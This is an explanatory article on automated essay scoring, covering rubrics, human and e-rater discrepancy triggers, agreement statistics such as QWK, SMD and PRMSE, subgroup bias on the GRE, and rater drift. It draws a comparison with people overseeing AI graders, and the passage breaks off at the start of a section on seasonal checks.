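# Human review triggered by disagreement in automated test scoring, and its use for overseeing AI

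## How people and machines score written answers

Automated scoring uses computer programs to mark essays and short written answers in tests. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when E. B. Page published "The imminence of grading essays by computer". Such programs now mark answers on admissions tests, English-language tests and school examinations. A large part of their appeal is that they can handle many answers. Texas scored about 9.7 million written answers from its reading and language arts tests in a single season, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). An agency that scores by machine typically still has people read some of the answers, and it needs a rule for choosing which. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar choice, because they use AI systems to grade the output of other AI systems and have a limited number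 of people to check the grades.

### Scoring by people

A multiple-choice question has a key. An essay has none, so the developers of a test write a rubric, a scale with a description of the work that earns each score. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives an illustrative writing test on which a 5 goes to an articulate response with a clear meaning, a 3 to an obviously flawed one that still shows competence, and a 1 to writing with fundamental deficiencies. (ETS is the American testing organisation that produces the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.)

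Two sensible teachers can read these descriptions and disagree about where "obviously flawed" ends and "seriously weak" begins. The developers therefore also assemble exemplars, which are real answers whose scores a panel of experts has agreed on. The exemplars cover every score point, different ways of answering, and awkward cases such as an answer on the wrong topic. New raters study the rubric and the exemplars, then take a qualifying test on other answers with agreed scores. Commonly, a rater who fails gets a second try, and one who fails again is retrained or dismissed.

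Raters who pass the test can still make errors later in the week. ETS's 2013 list of common rater errors includes inconsistency, the halo effect (one feature of an essay colours the rater's view of all the others), the influence of answers the rater has just marked, and drift (a change over time in how a rater scores answers of the same quality). Supervisors look for these errors by rereading some of each rater's work and by mixing pre-scored answers into the queue. In ETS's examples, one answer in twenty is pre-scored for an experienced and stable group of raters, and one in ten for a group that scores only once a year. ETS also wants answers to reach raters at random, with as little information as possible about who wrote them, so that chance, rather than school or nationality, determines which test takers get a harsh rater.

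Even good raters differ, so agencies pay for second readings. Some have two people score every essay. Others double-score only a portion, typically 10–20% in American state programs, according to *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper from Measurement Incorporated, a company that scores tests under contract. When the two scores differ by more than a set amount, the answer goes to adjudication, where it gets another human reading and a rule turns all the scores into the score of record, which the agency reports.

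The rule for resolving disagreements between raters can change a score by most of a point. If two raters give an essay 2 and 4, and a third gives it 4, averaging all three scores produces 3.3, while dropping the outlier produces 4. ETS averages all three in its illustrative program and notes that researchers have advised against dropping the discrepant score in some cases. The Texas Education Agency adds the two raters' essay scores if they are the same or adjacent. If they are further apart, it replaces both with double an expert's score.

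### Fitting an engine to human scores

A scoring engine is a program that gives a written answer the score it predicts a trained human would give. The first of its two steps turns the text into numbers called features. For e-rater, the essay engine that ETS built, these include measures of grammar, usage, spelling, repetitive style, organisation and vocabulary. Other engines record only whether certain sequences of letters or words occur in the answer, which has no direct connection with any element of good writing.

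The second step turns the features into a score. In ETS's example this is a weighted sum of ten features,

$$M = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{10} f_{10},$$

where $M$ is the machine score, the $f$'s are the features and the $w$'s are weights. A computer finds the weights (none of the ten feature weights may be negative) that minimise the sum of the squared differences between $M$ and the human score, over a large set of essays that people have already marked. An engine can match those essays closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some back. The contractor that fitted the engine for the Texas Education Agency in 2024 used 70% of the human-scored answers to fit its models, 15% to combine pairs of models into one, and 15% to test the result.

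The engine is fitted to human scores and then tested against them, so the procedure has no separate standard of good writing. ETS concludes that the evidence for an engine's scores can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human scores. Poor human scoring also makes the fitted model less accurate. In ETS's experience, when agreement between two human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (defined below), is under 0.60, the model is nearly always too inaccurate to use.

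An agency with a scoring engine can report the machine score alone. It can also average the machine score, then called a contributory score, with a human score to get the score of record, perhaps with unequal weights. Or it can use the machine score as a check score, which only determines whether another human should read the answer and never enters the score of record. ETS expects averaged scores to be more reliable and prefers them when the evidence for the engine is strong. It considers check scores the more cautious option, for engines with less clear evidence.

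### Four reasons to call in a person

When a human and a machine both score an answer, the testing agency sets a discrepancy trigger, a rule that calls in another human rater if the two scores are more than a set amount apart. The best-known case is the GRE. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that compares the e-rater score with the one a person assigned. The saving is modest, since a person still reads every answer and the engine replaces only the routine second reader. ETS points out that if the machine's scores agree poorly with human scores, the check misses bad human scores and sends sound ones for rereading.

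In the older arrangement, two people score each answer, and their scores may differ. Because both had the same training and use the same rubric, their disagreements come mostly from individual idiosyncrasies, which a further reading helps to average out.

To find doubtful scores among answers that no human has read, developers fit a second statistical model that uses the pattern of the engine's outputs to estimate how likely its score is to match a human's. Answers with the lowest estimates go to people, a practice known as low-confidence routing, which Texas has used since it adopted machine scoring for most of its written answers. A cruder tool used alongside it is the condition code, a label for an unusual answer, such as one that is blank, copied or off topic. Some codes also send the answer to a person. Routing of this kind saves far more labour than a check score because most answers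 never reach a human reader. However, it can miss a wrong score that has a high confidence estimate, since there is no second score to compare it with.

Finally, a testing program may send humans a random audit sample, chosen regardless of the machine's score or confidence. This is an inefficient way to find errors, because most of the sampled answers will have acceptable scores. But it is the only one of these arrangements that shows how the engine performs on answers in general. Agreement figures understate the engine's performance if they come only from low-confidence answers, and overstate it if they come only from the rest.

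The size of the sample limits which faults it can reveal. If an agency rereads 5% of 10,000 essays and finds agreement of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an engine that has broken down. But the sample is too small to reliably detect a fault that affects one essay in a thousand, because it will contain only 0.5 such essays on average.

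### Exact agreement, weighted kappa and the difference in means

Suppose that two raters score the same $N$ answers, and let $O_{ij}$ be the number of answers to which rater 1 gives score $i$ and rater 2 gives score $j$. Exact agreement is the share of answers with identical scores:

$$\text{exact agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i O_{ii}.$$

The exact agreement rate is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the errors. For example, each rater might score 100 answers as 0, 1 or 2 and give 25 zeros, 45 ones and 30 twos. In one case, all the disagreements are by one point.

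| Small disagreements only | Rater 2 gives 0 | Rater 2 gives 1 | Rater 2 gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gives 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Rater 1 gives 1 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Rater 1 gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

In the second case half of them are of two points, the whole length of the scale.

| Some large disagreements | Rater 2 gives 0 | Rater 2 gives 1 | Rater 2 gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gives 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
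| Rater 1 gives 1 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Rater 1 gives 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Exact agreement is 80% in both cases. If a score difference of more than one point triggers a third reading, no answers would get one in the first case and ten would in the second.

Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, separates the two cases. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size and compares the total with what chance would produce:

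$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{r_i\,c_j}{N}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of answers that rater 1 scores $i$, and $c_j$ is the number that rater 2 scores $j$. $E_{ij}$ is therefore the expected number of answers scored $i$ by rater 1 and $j$ by rater 2 if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them without regard to the answers. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

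In both tables, the expected count is 11.25 in each cell that pairs 0 with 1, 13.5 in each that pairs 1 with 2, and 7.5 in each that pairs 0 with 2. There are two cells of each kind, and those that pair 0 with 2 have a weight of four, so the denominator is $22.5 + 27 + 60 = 109.5$. When all 20 disagreements are by one point, the numerator is 20 and QWK is $1 - 20/109.5 = 0.82$. When ten are by one point and ten are by two, the numerator is $10 + 40 = 50$ and QWK drops to 0.54. The drop comes entirely from the squared weights, since plain kappa, which also corrects for chance but treats every disagreement alike, is 0.69 in both cases.

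The standardized mean difference, or SMD, shows whether one rater is more generous than the other:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{M} - \bar{H}}{s},$$

where $\bar{M}$ and $\bar{H}$ are the average machine and human scores and $s$ is the standard deviation, either of the human scores or pooled across both. In the two tables above it is zero, since the raters hand out the same mix of scores and their individual errors cancel. The standard deviation in the example is 0.74 points. An engine that scored eleven answers in a hundred one point too high, and got the rest right, would have an SMD of about 0.15.

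### The usual limits

That figure of 0.15 is a common boundary. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed the limits that much of the industry still uses for engines that work alongside human raters on high-stakes tests. The QWK between engine and human should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The SMD should be within 0.15 of zero.

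The 0.70 threshold comes from squaring the correlation. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that 0.70 squared is 0.49, so the scoring model accounts for about half the variance in the scores and the rest is error. (QWK equals the correlation when two raters have the same mean and spread, as in the tables above.) Half is a natural place to draw a line, but the arithmetic doesn't make it the right one for a given test.

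The 0.10 limit also requires a comparison with the people the engine would replace. If two humans reach 0.88 on an essay question, an engine at 0.74 meets the first criterion but falls 0.14 below them, which is a real loss of accuracy. ETS defends the 0.10 and 0.15 limits mainly from experience. It says that it and other organisations have used these or similar criteria productively, and that there is some evidence the criteria have kept seriously flawed scores out of use.

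Following Williamson and colleagues, programs commonly require the SMD within each group of test takers to stay below 0.10 or 0.15, a limit as strict as the overall one or stricter. ETS gives fairness as the reason, meaning that the engine should not on average raise or lower a group's scores relative to its human scores. Programs need to check each group separately because the overall SMD can mask a large gap. If an engine overscores a group that makes up a tenth of test takers by 0.30 standard deviations and is accurate on average for everyone else, the overall SMD is only 0.03.

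ETS does not want evaluators to apply any of these numbers mechanically. In one of its hypothetical cases, two essay questions show subgroup differences of 0.12 and 0.145. The evaluators keep the first question, where the group is small and the question has no apparent fault, and drop the second, where the group is large and the wording looks problematic.

### Objections to QWK

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2023), object to accepting or rejecting a scoring engine on QWK alone. In their simplest example, one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, even though they still agree on that essay and still differ by one point on each of the other two.

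The same effect appears with real data. Doewes and colleagues took a public collection of essays, each scored by two people, and fitted engines to three versions of the human result: the higher of the two scores, their mean, and their sum. The sum, which has the longest scale, gave the highest QWK for all six essay questions. For one question, QWK was 0.70 with the sum and 0.68 with each of the other two versions, so only the sum met the usual limit of 0.70, although the raters' original scores were the same in all three cases. The Texas Education Agency applies the 0.70 limit to essay scores that are sums of two ratings, and on this evidence such scores meet it more easily.

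QWK also depends on how the scores are distributed. In another example from Doewes and colleagues, two raters mark 1,000 essays, give nearly all of them a 9, and differ on four. They agree on 99.6% of the essays by the scores listed (the paper says 99.8%), but QWK is only 0.49. In a third exercise, the researchers rearranged the agreements in a table of scores from 0 to 3 and left the errors unchanged. QWK was 0.60 when agreement was concentrated on one score near the middle of the scale, and 0.86 when the same number of agreements was moved to the end.

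These objections are not equally strong. If almost every essay earns a 9, a program that gave every essay a 9 would agree with people almost perfectly but would be useless for telling essays apart, so a low QWK is informative there. QWK's sensitivity to the scale is harder to defend, because the choice between a sum and a mean has nothing to do with the quality of the scoring. Doewes and colleagues suggest weighting disagreements by their size instead of the square of their size, which made the results more stable across the three versions. They add that the threshold of 0.70 would then need replacing. ETS also holds that no single threshold suits every test, and notes that short scales tend to lower QWK but raise exact agreement.

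Noise in the human scores is a further difficulty. Let $T$ be a test taker's true score in the technical sense, the average that an answer would get if a very large number of trained raters read it. If two raters correlate at 0.70, then even an engine that predicted $T$ perfectly would correlate with a single rater at only $\sqrt{0.70}$, about 0.84. Statisticians at ETS therefore favour a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

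$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }(M-T)^2}{\text{variance of }T}.$$

PRMSE requires a sample of answers with two human scores each, to estimate how noisy the raters are. ETS treats a PRMSE of 0.70 as a rough minimum, and 0.95 as the level at which machine and human scores become interchangeable for most purposes. The measures can give very different results. Casabianca and colleagues report a test question on which an engine had an excellent QWK (0.86) and SMD (0.01) but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

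### What agreement with a human cannot show

Even a better statistic measures only agreement between the engine's scores and human scores. ETS notes that reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly, but that doesn't mean a mathematics test measures reading. An engine's scores can likewise track human scores even if they are based on features that merely accompany good writing in the essays collected so far. If students change how they write, those features may no longer accompany good writing.

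ETS points out that when answers are assigned to raters at random, the difference between two human scores can be related to test takers' characteristics only by chance. The difference between a human score and a machine score includes the same human noise, but it may also include a systematic error, such as a tendency to overrate essays from one country or in one style. A person and a machine could therefore have the same QWK as two people, while the machine scores some group of students unfairly. A discrepancy trigger will not reliably correct this, because a steady bias of half a point may be too small to bring in another reader.

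Errors that all the raters share do not show up in these figures. If every trained rater overvalues long words, two raters will agree about an essay full of them, and an engine fitted to their scores will reproduce the error. Evidence against shared errors has to come from what the features measure, from other tests of the same skill, or from feeding the engine nonsense to see whether it earns a high score. People disagree about how much of this evidence an agency should demand. In Australia, high agreement figures did not prevent a decision against machine marking.

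### The resemblance to overseeing AI

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. One common method uses a language-model judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems. Much as in a scoring centre, a cheap automatic grader covers everything, a few people can reread a fraction of the work, and somebody has to decide which fraction and check that the grader still matches human judgement. Testing agencies have had to write rules for this, attach numbers to them and apply them to millions of answers, so their practice is an obvious model to study. The comparison works best when there is too much output to check, and much less well when the output is too difficult, because every procedure described above relies on trained people who can judge an answer's worth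 fairly consistently.

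## The GRE: a machine score that checks a human rater

Until 1999, people graded every essay on the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools. After that, a person and e-rater graded them together, according to Syvum's *Scoring Information for GMAT Analytical Writing*, a test-preparation page. The GRE used only human readers until 2008. ETS had found that one essay read by one person did not give reliable scores, so GRE test takers wrote two essays and at least two people read each one. ETS passed the cost of training and paying these readers on to test takers in the registration fee.

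*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a 2004 proposal by Brent Bridgeman of ETS to eliminate most second readings. One person would score each essay, and e-rater would score it in the background as a check. A second person would read the essay only if the two scores were too far apart, in case the first reader was tired or something in the essay misled e-rater.

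The proposal was partly a response to critics who said that clever nonsense could fool an engine, that a brilliant but unconventional essay might get a low score, and that an engine fitted to the writing of native speakers might misjudge everyone else. Having a person read every essay is a reasonable guard against the first two problems, but the third proved to be the serious one for the GRE.

Bridgeman tested the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. He tried to predict the all-human score from one sitting using four ways of scoring the essays from the other.

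| Scoring at the other sitting | Within half a point of the target | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human per essay | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans per essay | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

A second reader for every essay added 3.7 percentage points to the first column. The check added 2.6 points, or about 70% as much, and needed a second reader only about 15% of the time. All four figures are close together, probably because people write better on some days than on others, which no scoring method can fix. The best result came from letting the machine score count, which is awkward for the proposal. Monaghan and Bridgeman recommended the check for test users who would be uncomfortable letting the machine score count.

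### The rule, step by step

ETS adopted the check in 2008. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS studies, give the procedure for each essay:

1. A trained person scores the essay on a scale from 1 to 6, with 0 for an essay that is off topic.
2. E-rater produces its own score, which can fall between whole numbers.
3. If the two scores are no more than half a point apart, the human score becomes the score of record for the essay.
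4. If they are further apart, a second person scores the essay, and the average of the two human scores replaces the first.
5. If the two people differ by more than a point, another person reads the essay.

Under the older all-human procedure, when an essay had three scores, ETS averaged the two closest. It then averaged the results for the two essays and rounded up to the nearest half point.

Suppose the first reader gives an essay a 3. If e-rater produces 3.4, the 3 stands. If it produces 3.7, a second person reads the essay, and if that person gives a 4, the score is 3.5. If the second person gives a 5, a third person reads it, and if the third also gives a 5, the score is 5, the average of the two closest scores. The test taker gains two points because the machine score differed from the first reader's by 0.7, but the machine score is not included in the average.

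Other chapters in the collection describe the trigger as any difference between the human score and the rounded e-rater score. This is practically the same rule, because human scores are whole numbers and a machine score more than half a point away rounds to a different one.

The half-point threshold is tighter than the one-point threshold that ETS uses between two people because e-rater scored some groups of test takers differently from human readers. Ramineni and colleagues tested whether e-rater could replace one of the two human readers, using more than 750,000 essays from September 2006 to September 2007. GRE test takers wrote an "issue" essay, arguing for a view on a general topic, and an "argument" essay, criticising the reasoning in a short passage. On issue essays, e-rater's correlation with a human averaged 0.06 higher than the correlation between two humans. But its scores for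 test takers in China were as much as 0.60 standard deviations above the human scores, and on argument essays its scores for African American test takers were up to 0.18 standard deviations below. The researchers therefore decided against averaging human and machine scores. They chose the half-point threshold because, with it, no group's reported scores differed enough to be flagged.

Filters also send some essays to a second person regardless of the scores. They check for heavy repetition, irrelevance, unusual length and a large number of errors, and they flagged about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays. The length filter originally flagged anything over 800 words. Many of the essays it caught had 800 to 1,000 words, and people had given the top score to 35% of those on issue questions and 74% of those on argument questions, so ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

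Some of the filters came from an experiment in which ETS told a group of professors, students and testing specialists how e-rater worked and asked them to write essays that it would score wrongly. Of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate, it overrated 26. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. For 20 of those 26 essays, the machine score was at least a point above the average of two human readers. Under the GRE rule, such an essay would have gone to a second human reader, and the inflated machine score would not have helped its writer.

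### How the threshold sets the workload

A simple model shows what a tighter threshold costs. The figures in it are illustrative and do not come from ETS. Suppose that human and machine errors are independent and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 0.6 points for the human and 0.4 for the machine. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.72$. If the threshold is $t$ and the machine scores essays too high by $b$ points on average, the share that go to a second person is

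$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-b}{s}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-t-b}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Threshold | Unbiased machine | Machine 0.25 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 49% | 51% |
| 1.0 point | 17% | 19% |

Doubling the threshold cuts second readings by about two-thirds. When ETS simulated the half-point rule on real essays, 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays needed a second human reading. An essay therefore needed 1.4 to 1.5 human readings on average instead of two, a reduction of a little over a quarter. Monaghan and Bridgeman do not state the threshold behind their figure of 15%, but this model gives about the same figure for a one-point threshold.

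In this model, when the human score is a full point off, the half-point rule catches the error 89% of the time, compared with only 50% for the one-point rule. But when the human score is exactly right, the half-point rule leads to an unnecessary second reading for 21% of essays, compared with 1% for the one-point rule.

A quarter-point bias is large by the usual standards, but it barely changes the totals in the table, so a manager who watched only the number of second readings would probably miss it.

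### A deliberately biased engine

When ETS revised the GRE in 2011, it introduced variants of the essay questions with more specific instructions, such as to examine an argument's unstated assumptions, which made memorised answers harder to use. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), Breyer, Attali and colleagues investigated in four phases whether e-rater's score would still work as a check on the human rater.

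They first examined how consistently people scored the new questions, and found the human scores good enough to fit and evaluate an engine. In the second phase they compared eight versions of e-rater for each type of essay. The versions had separate weights for each question, each variant or each group of variants, or a single "generic" set of weights for all questions. They tested each of these four weightings with and without features that measure content. The generic version was a good alternative to the specialised ones, and it lets ETS add a question without fitting a new model. In the third phase they confirmed the result for individual ratings, essay scores and the overall writing score, using data from people who took the test between 18 March and 18 June 2012.

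In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased the engine to imitate one that ETS had fitted to essays from a weaker group of test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before.

A biased machine score can bring reported scores closer to what two human readers would have given, because it is far from the human score more often and so sends more essays to a second reader. An engine that never came within half a point of a human would send every essay to a second reader. The reported scores would then match two-person scoring perfectly, and the agency would save nothing. Agreement between reported scores and all-human scores is therefore a poor measure of the engine under a check-score rule, since a worse engine can increase that agreement. Still, an advantage of the rule is that a fault of this kind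 mainly costs the agency money.

### Groups that e-rater and people scored differently

The gap for test takers in China persisted. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, tried to find its causes. An earlier version of their study, which Wendler and Bridgeman include, used 1,000 essays from July 2009 to February 2010 for each of 215 questions. These are some of the averages for issue essays.

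| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test centres in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| Test centres in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Test centres in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 |

The difference for China was 0.45 points, or 0.68 standard deviations. No other country or ethnic group in the comparison had a difference above 0.10 standard deviations on issue essays. On argument essays, e-rater's scores were too low for African American test takers and test takers in Taiwan.

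One suspected cause is memorised text. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, in another study in the collection, noted that Taiwan shares a language with mainland China but had no comparable gap, so the writers' first language was unlikely to be the cause. They suggested that coaching schools on the mainland encouraged students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical prose. Human raters learn to mark down text that does not address the question, but e-rater could not recognise such text. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where generic passages are harder to use. This evidence is circumstantial but fits the pattern well.

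The essays' features suggest a second cause. Issue essays from China were longer than average and had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, but scored higher for organisation and vocabulary. Five expert raters reread 403 of the essays with the largest disagreements, written by test takers from China and Taiwan and by African American test takers. They judged that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length, and sometimes gave too little for content.

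Ramineni and Williamson connect this to a difference in method. E-rater adds up its features with fixed weights, whereas the human raters seemed to apply conditional rules. A rater might, for example, give no more than a 3 to any essay whose errors obscure its meaning. A weighted sum has no such ceiling, so enough length or vocabulary can make up for any number of errors. The researchers considered faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both as possible explanations, and found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced the human ratings. Their conclusions are hypotheses, and the rereading covered only the most extreme cases, which may not explain the average gap.

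Whatever caused the differences, Ramineni and Williamson report that the check and its thresholds kept them from harming test takers' scores, on single essays or on the whole test. If ETS had averaged human and machine scores equally, half of the 0.45-point bias would have gone into the score for each essay from China, whereas none of it goes in directly under the check.

The machine score still has a smaller effect on the score of record, even though people supply every number in it, because it influences which human scores get a second look. If the machine is 0.45 points too high for some group, it will tend to be far from human scores that are too low and close to those that are too high. With the illustrative errors used above, the half-point rule would catch 99% of human scores that were a point too low for that group, but only 55% of those that were a point too high. The group's average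 would rise by about 0.06 points (ignoring third readings), compared with 0.23 points under equal averaging. That is small enough to be consistent with what ETS found.

ETS also addressed the suspected cause directly by developing software that compares essays to find shared text. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that trained analysts now use such software to review all GRE essays.

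### Letting the machine score count

Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing the check with a contributory score that combines human and machine scores, both for each essay and for the section as a whole. They used six samples of essays, some from regular test sessions and some from special validity studies, to compare six ways of computing scores.

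The statistical argument for this is simple. A check score that agrees with the human score has no further effect, although it contains information about the essay. A weighted average uses that information:

$$S = wM + (1-w)H,$$

where $H$ is the human score, $M$ is the machine score and $w$ is the machine's weight. If the errors are independent, the variance of the error in $S$ is $w^2\sigma_M^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_H^2$, where $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_H$ are the standard deviations of the machine and human errors. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

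$$w = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2}.$$

With the illustrative errors of 0.6 and 0.4 points, the best weight for the machine is 0.69. The next table extends this example to the other arrangements, again ignoring third readings. These are calculated values, not GRE results.

| Arrangement | Human readings per essay | Standard deviation of error | Effect on a group that the machine overrates by 0.45 |
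|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| One human, checked at 1.0 point | 1.17 | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| One human, checked at 0.5 points | 1.49 | 0.44 | +0.06 |
| Two humans | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Human and machine, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.36 | +0.23 |
| Human and machine, machine weight 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.31 |

The arrangements rank in the same order as in Bridgeman's 2004 test, with the human–machine average first, two humans second, and a checked human slightly behind them. The average is also the cheapest of the three, so it makes sense that ETS's researchers wanted to move to it.

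As the last column shows, the weighting that is most accurate for test takers in general also passes on the most bias. An agency can keep a discrepancy trigger alongside a contributory score, but a steady bias of this size will often be too small to set it off. Counting the machine score can also give test takers a reason to pad their essays, because padding may raise that score. Under the check, a padded essay gets only what the human reader thinks it is worth.

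The gain in accuracy also depends on the two errors being independent. If the person and the machine tend to overrate the same essays, averaging removes less error than the table shows.

### PRMSE and noisy human scores

To choose sensible weights, an agency needs to know how large the machine's errors are, separately from the human raters' errors. PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, separates the two by comparing the machine score with the true score $T$ rather than with one rater's score.

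Nobody observes $T$, but Casabianca and colleagues show how to get around that. If human errors are unrelated to machine errors, then

$$\text{average of }(M-T)^2 = \text{average of }(M-H)^2 - \sigma_H^2.$$

An agency can estimate $\sigma_H^2$ from essays that two people have scored, since it is half the average squared difference between their scores.

In the running example, the average squared difference is 0.52 between machine and human and 0.72 between two humans. Half of 0.72 is 0.36, and subtracting this from 0.52 leaves a mean squared error of 0.16 for the machine. If the true scores have a standard deviation of one point, PRMSE is $1 - 0.16/1 = 0.84$.

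Suppose the raters become careless and their errors grow from 0.6 to 0.9 points, while the engine stays the same. QWK between the machine and a human drops from 0.79 to 0.67, below the usual limit of 0.70, but PRMSE is still 0.84. An agency that looked only at QWK might reject a sound engine because of a problem with its raters.

The check-score rule makes PRMSE harder to estimate, because it produces second human scores only where the first human and the machine disagree. Ramineni and Williamson had two human scores only for discrepant essays, so they had to fit and evaluate their new models against single human scores. Estimating rater error from the discrepant essays would not have helped, since human scores that trigger a second reading are worse than average. In the running example with a half-point threshold, this method would overstate the variance of human errors by about 30%. A fair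 estimate requires second readings of a random sample of essays.

Casabianca and colleagues also studied how much a low PRMSE affects test takers' scores. They took an English test for schoolchildren and added noise to the engine's scores on one short writing question, where the engine had been nearly perfect (PRMSE 0.986). With the original engine, pupils' total scores typically differed by 2.5 points from those based on human scoring of that question (the standard deviation of total scores was about 60). When PRMSE fell to 0.70, the difference rose to 7 points. On a shortened version of the test, where the question counted for more, the difference rose from about 8 points to 14.

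PRMSE is much less sensitive to bias. The researchers had to increase the difference between the human and machine averages to about 0.37 standard deviations of the true scores before PRMSE dropped to 0.85, because the formula squares the difference. A bias that affects only some test takers is even harder to detect. If the engine in the running example overrated a tenth of test takers by 0.45 points, PRMSE would fall only from 0.84 to 0.82. PRMSE is good for separating machine error from rater error, but it is still necessary to compare averages group by group, which is how the problem with essays from China was found.

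### What ETS does now

Test-preparation companies give conflicting accounts of GRE scoring. PowerScore wrote that, as of 2015, e-rater had never assigned an official writing score and only checked the human one. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes the score as an average of human and machine ratings. Both could have been right at different times, since ETS researchers published their case for the change from checking to averaging in 2017.

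ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) does not make clear whether the e-rater score is used only to check the human score or also counts toward the final score. It states that essays are scored on a six-point scale, "including receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine", but its description of essay scoring mentions no threshold and no number of human readers. The guide therefore does not establish that the half-point rule is the GRE's current practice. The well-documented version of the procedure is the one that ETS introduced in 2008 and was still using in 2014.

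Since 22 September 2023, the GRE writing section has had one essay instead of two. Averaging two essays used to cancel some of the scoring error. If the errors on the two essays were independent, an error of 0.44 points on each became 0.31 points in the average. With one essay, the reported score contains all the error that the scoring procedure leaves.

ETS has moved further away from human scoring on the TOEFL, its test of English for people who mostly speak another language. TOEFL Resources, a blog about the test, notes that each spoken or written response traditionally got both a human score and a machine score. It quotes a newer ETS document saying that AI does most of the scoring and human raters review a sample. For the version of the test introduced in 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says that its AI engine will score the speaking and writing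 responses. ETS still calls human rating critical because the engines learn from human ratings. The exact division of labour is unclear, since *2026 TOEFL iBT*, a notice from Sabancı University, which uses the test, says that both human raters and the engine evaluate the responses. But a discrepancy trigger like the GRE's cannot flag a response that has no human score.

ETS researchers have considered what might replace the human score. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) discuss a contributory score that combines several AI scores from different sources to cover more of the skill the test is meant to measure. They also argue that scores from a general-purpose language model need more supporting evidence than scores from an engine like e-rater. The features in e-rater were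 chosen to match a rubric and fitted to human ratings, whereas a language model can produce a score from a written instruction without being fitted to human ratings. The agency then has to establish separately that the model's scores agree with people's, and it still needs human scores to do so.

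## Detecting drift in human raters and scoring engines

Agreement figures compare scores from the same period. An agency that reports results every year also needs a 4 this year to mean what a 4 meant last year, and agreement between raters is poor evidence that it does. Suppose all the raters on a team start giving a 3 to borderline essays that used to get a 4. Any two of them still agree, so exact agreement, QWK and the SMD between them barely change, while test takers' scores fall. Adjudication doesn't help, because the extra reader comes from the same team.

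In Wendler and Bridgeman's collection of GRE studies, Frédéric Robin and Sooyeon Kim suggest that a whole pool of raters might drift as some raters retire and new ones join, or if seasonal changes in essay quality influence their scores.

An unaltered scoring engine will give the same essay the same score every time, but its scores can still drift when students change how they write. For example, an engine might add 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length because longer essays were better in its training data. If coaching schools then teach everyone to write half a standard deviation more, without writing any better, the average machine score rises by 0.15 points, and essays of the same quality earn more than before.

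To detect drift of either kind, an agency has to compare current scores with something that has not moved.

### Checks during a scoring season

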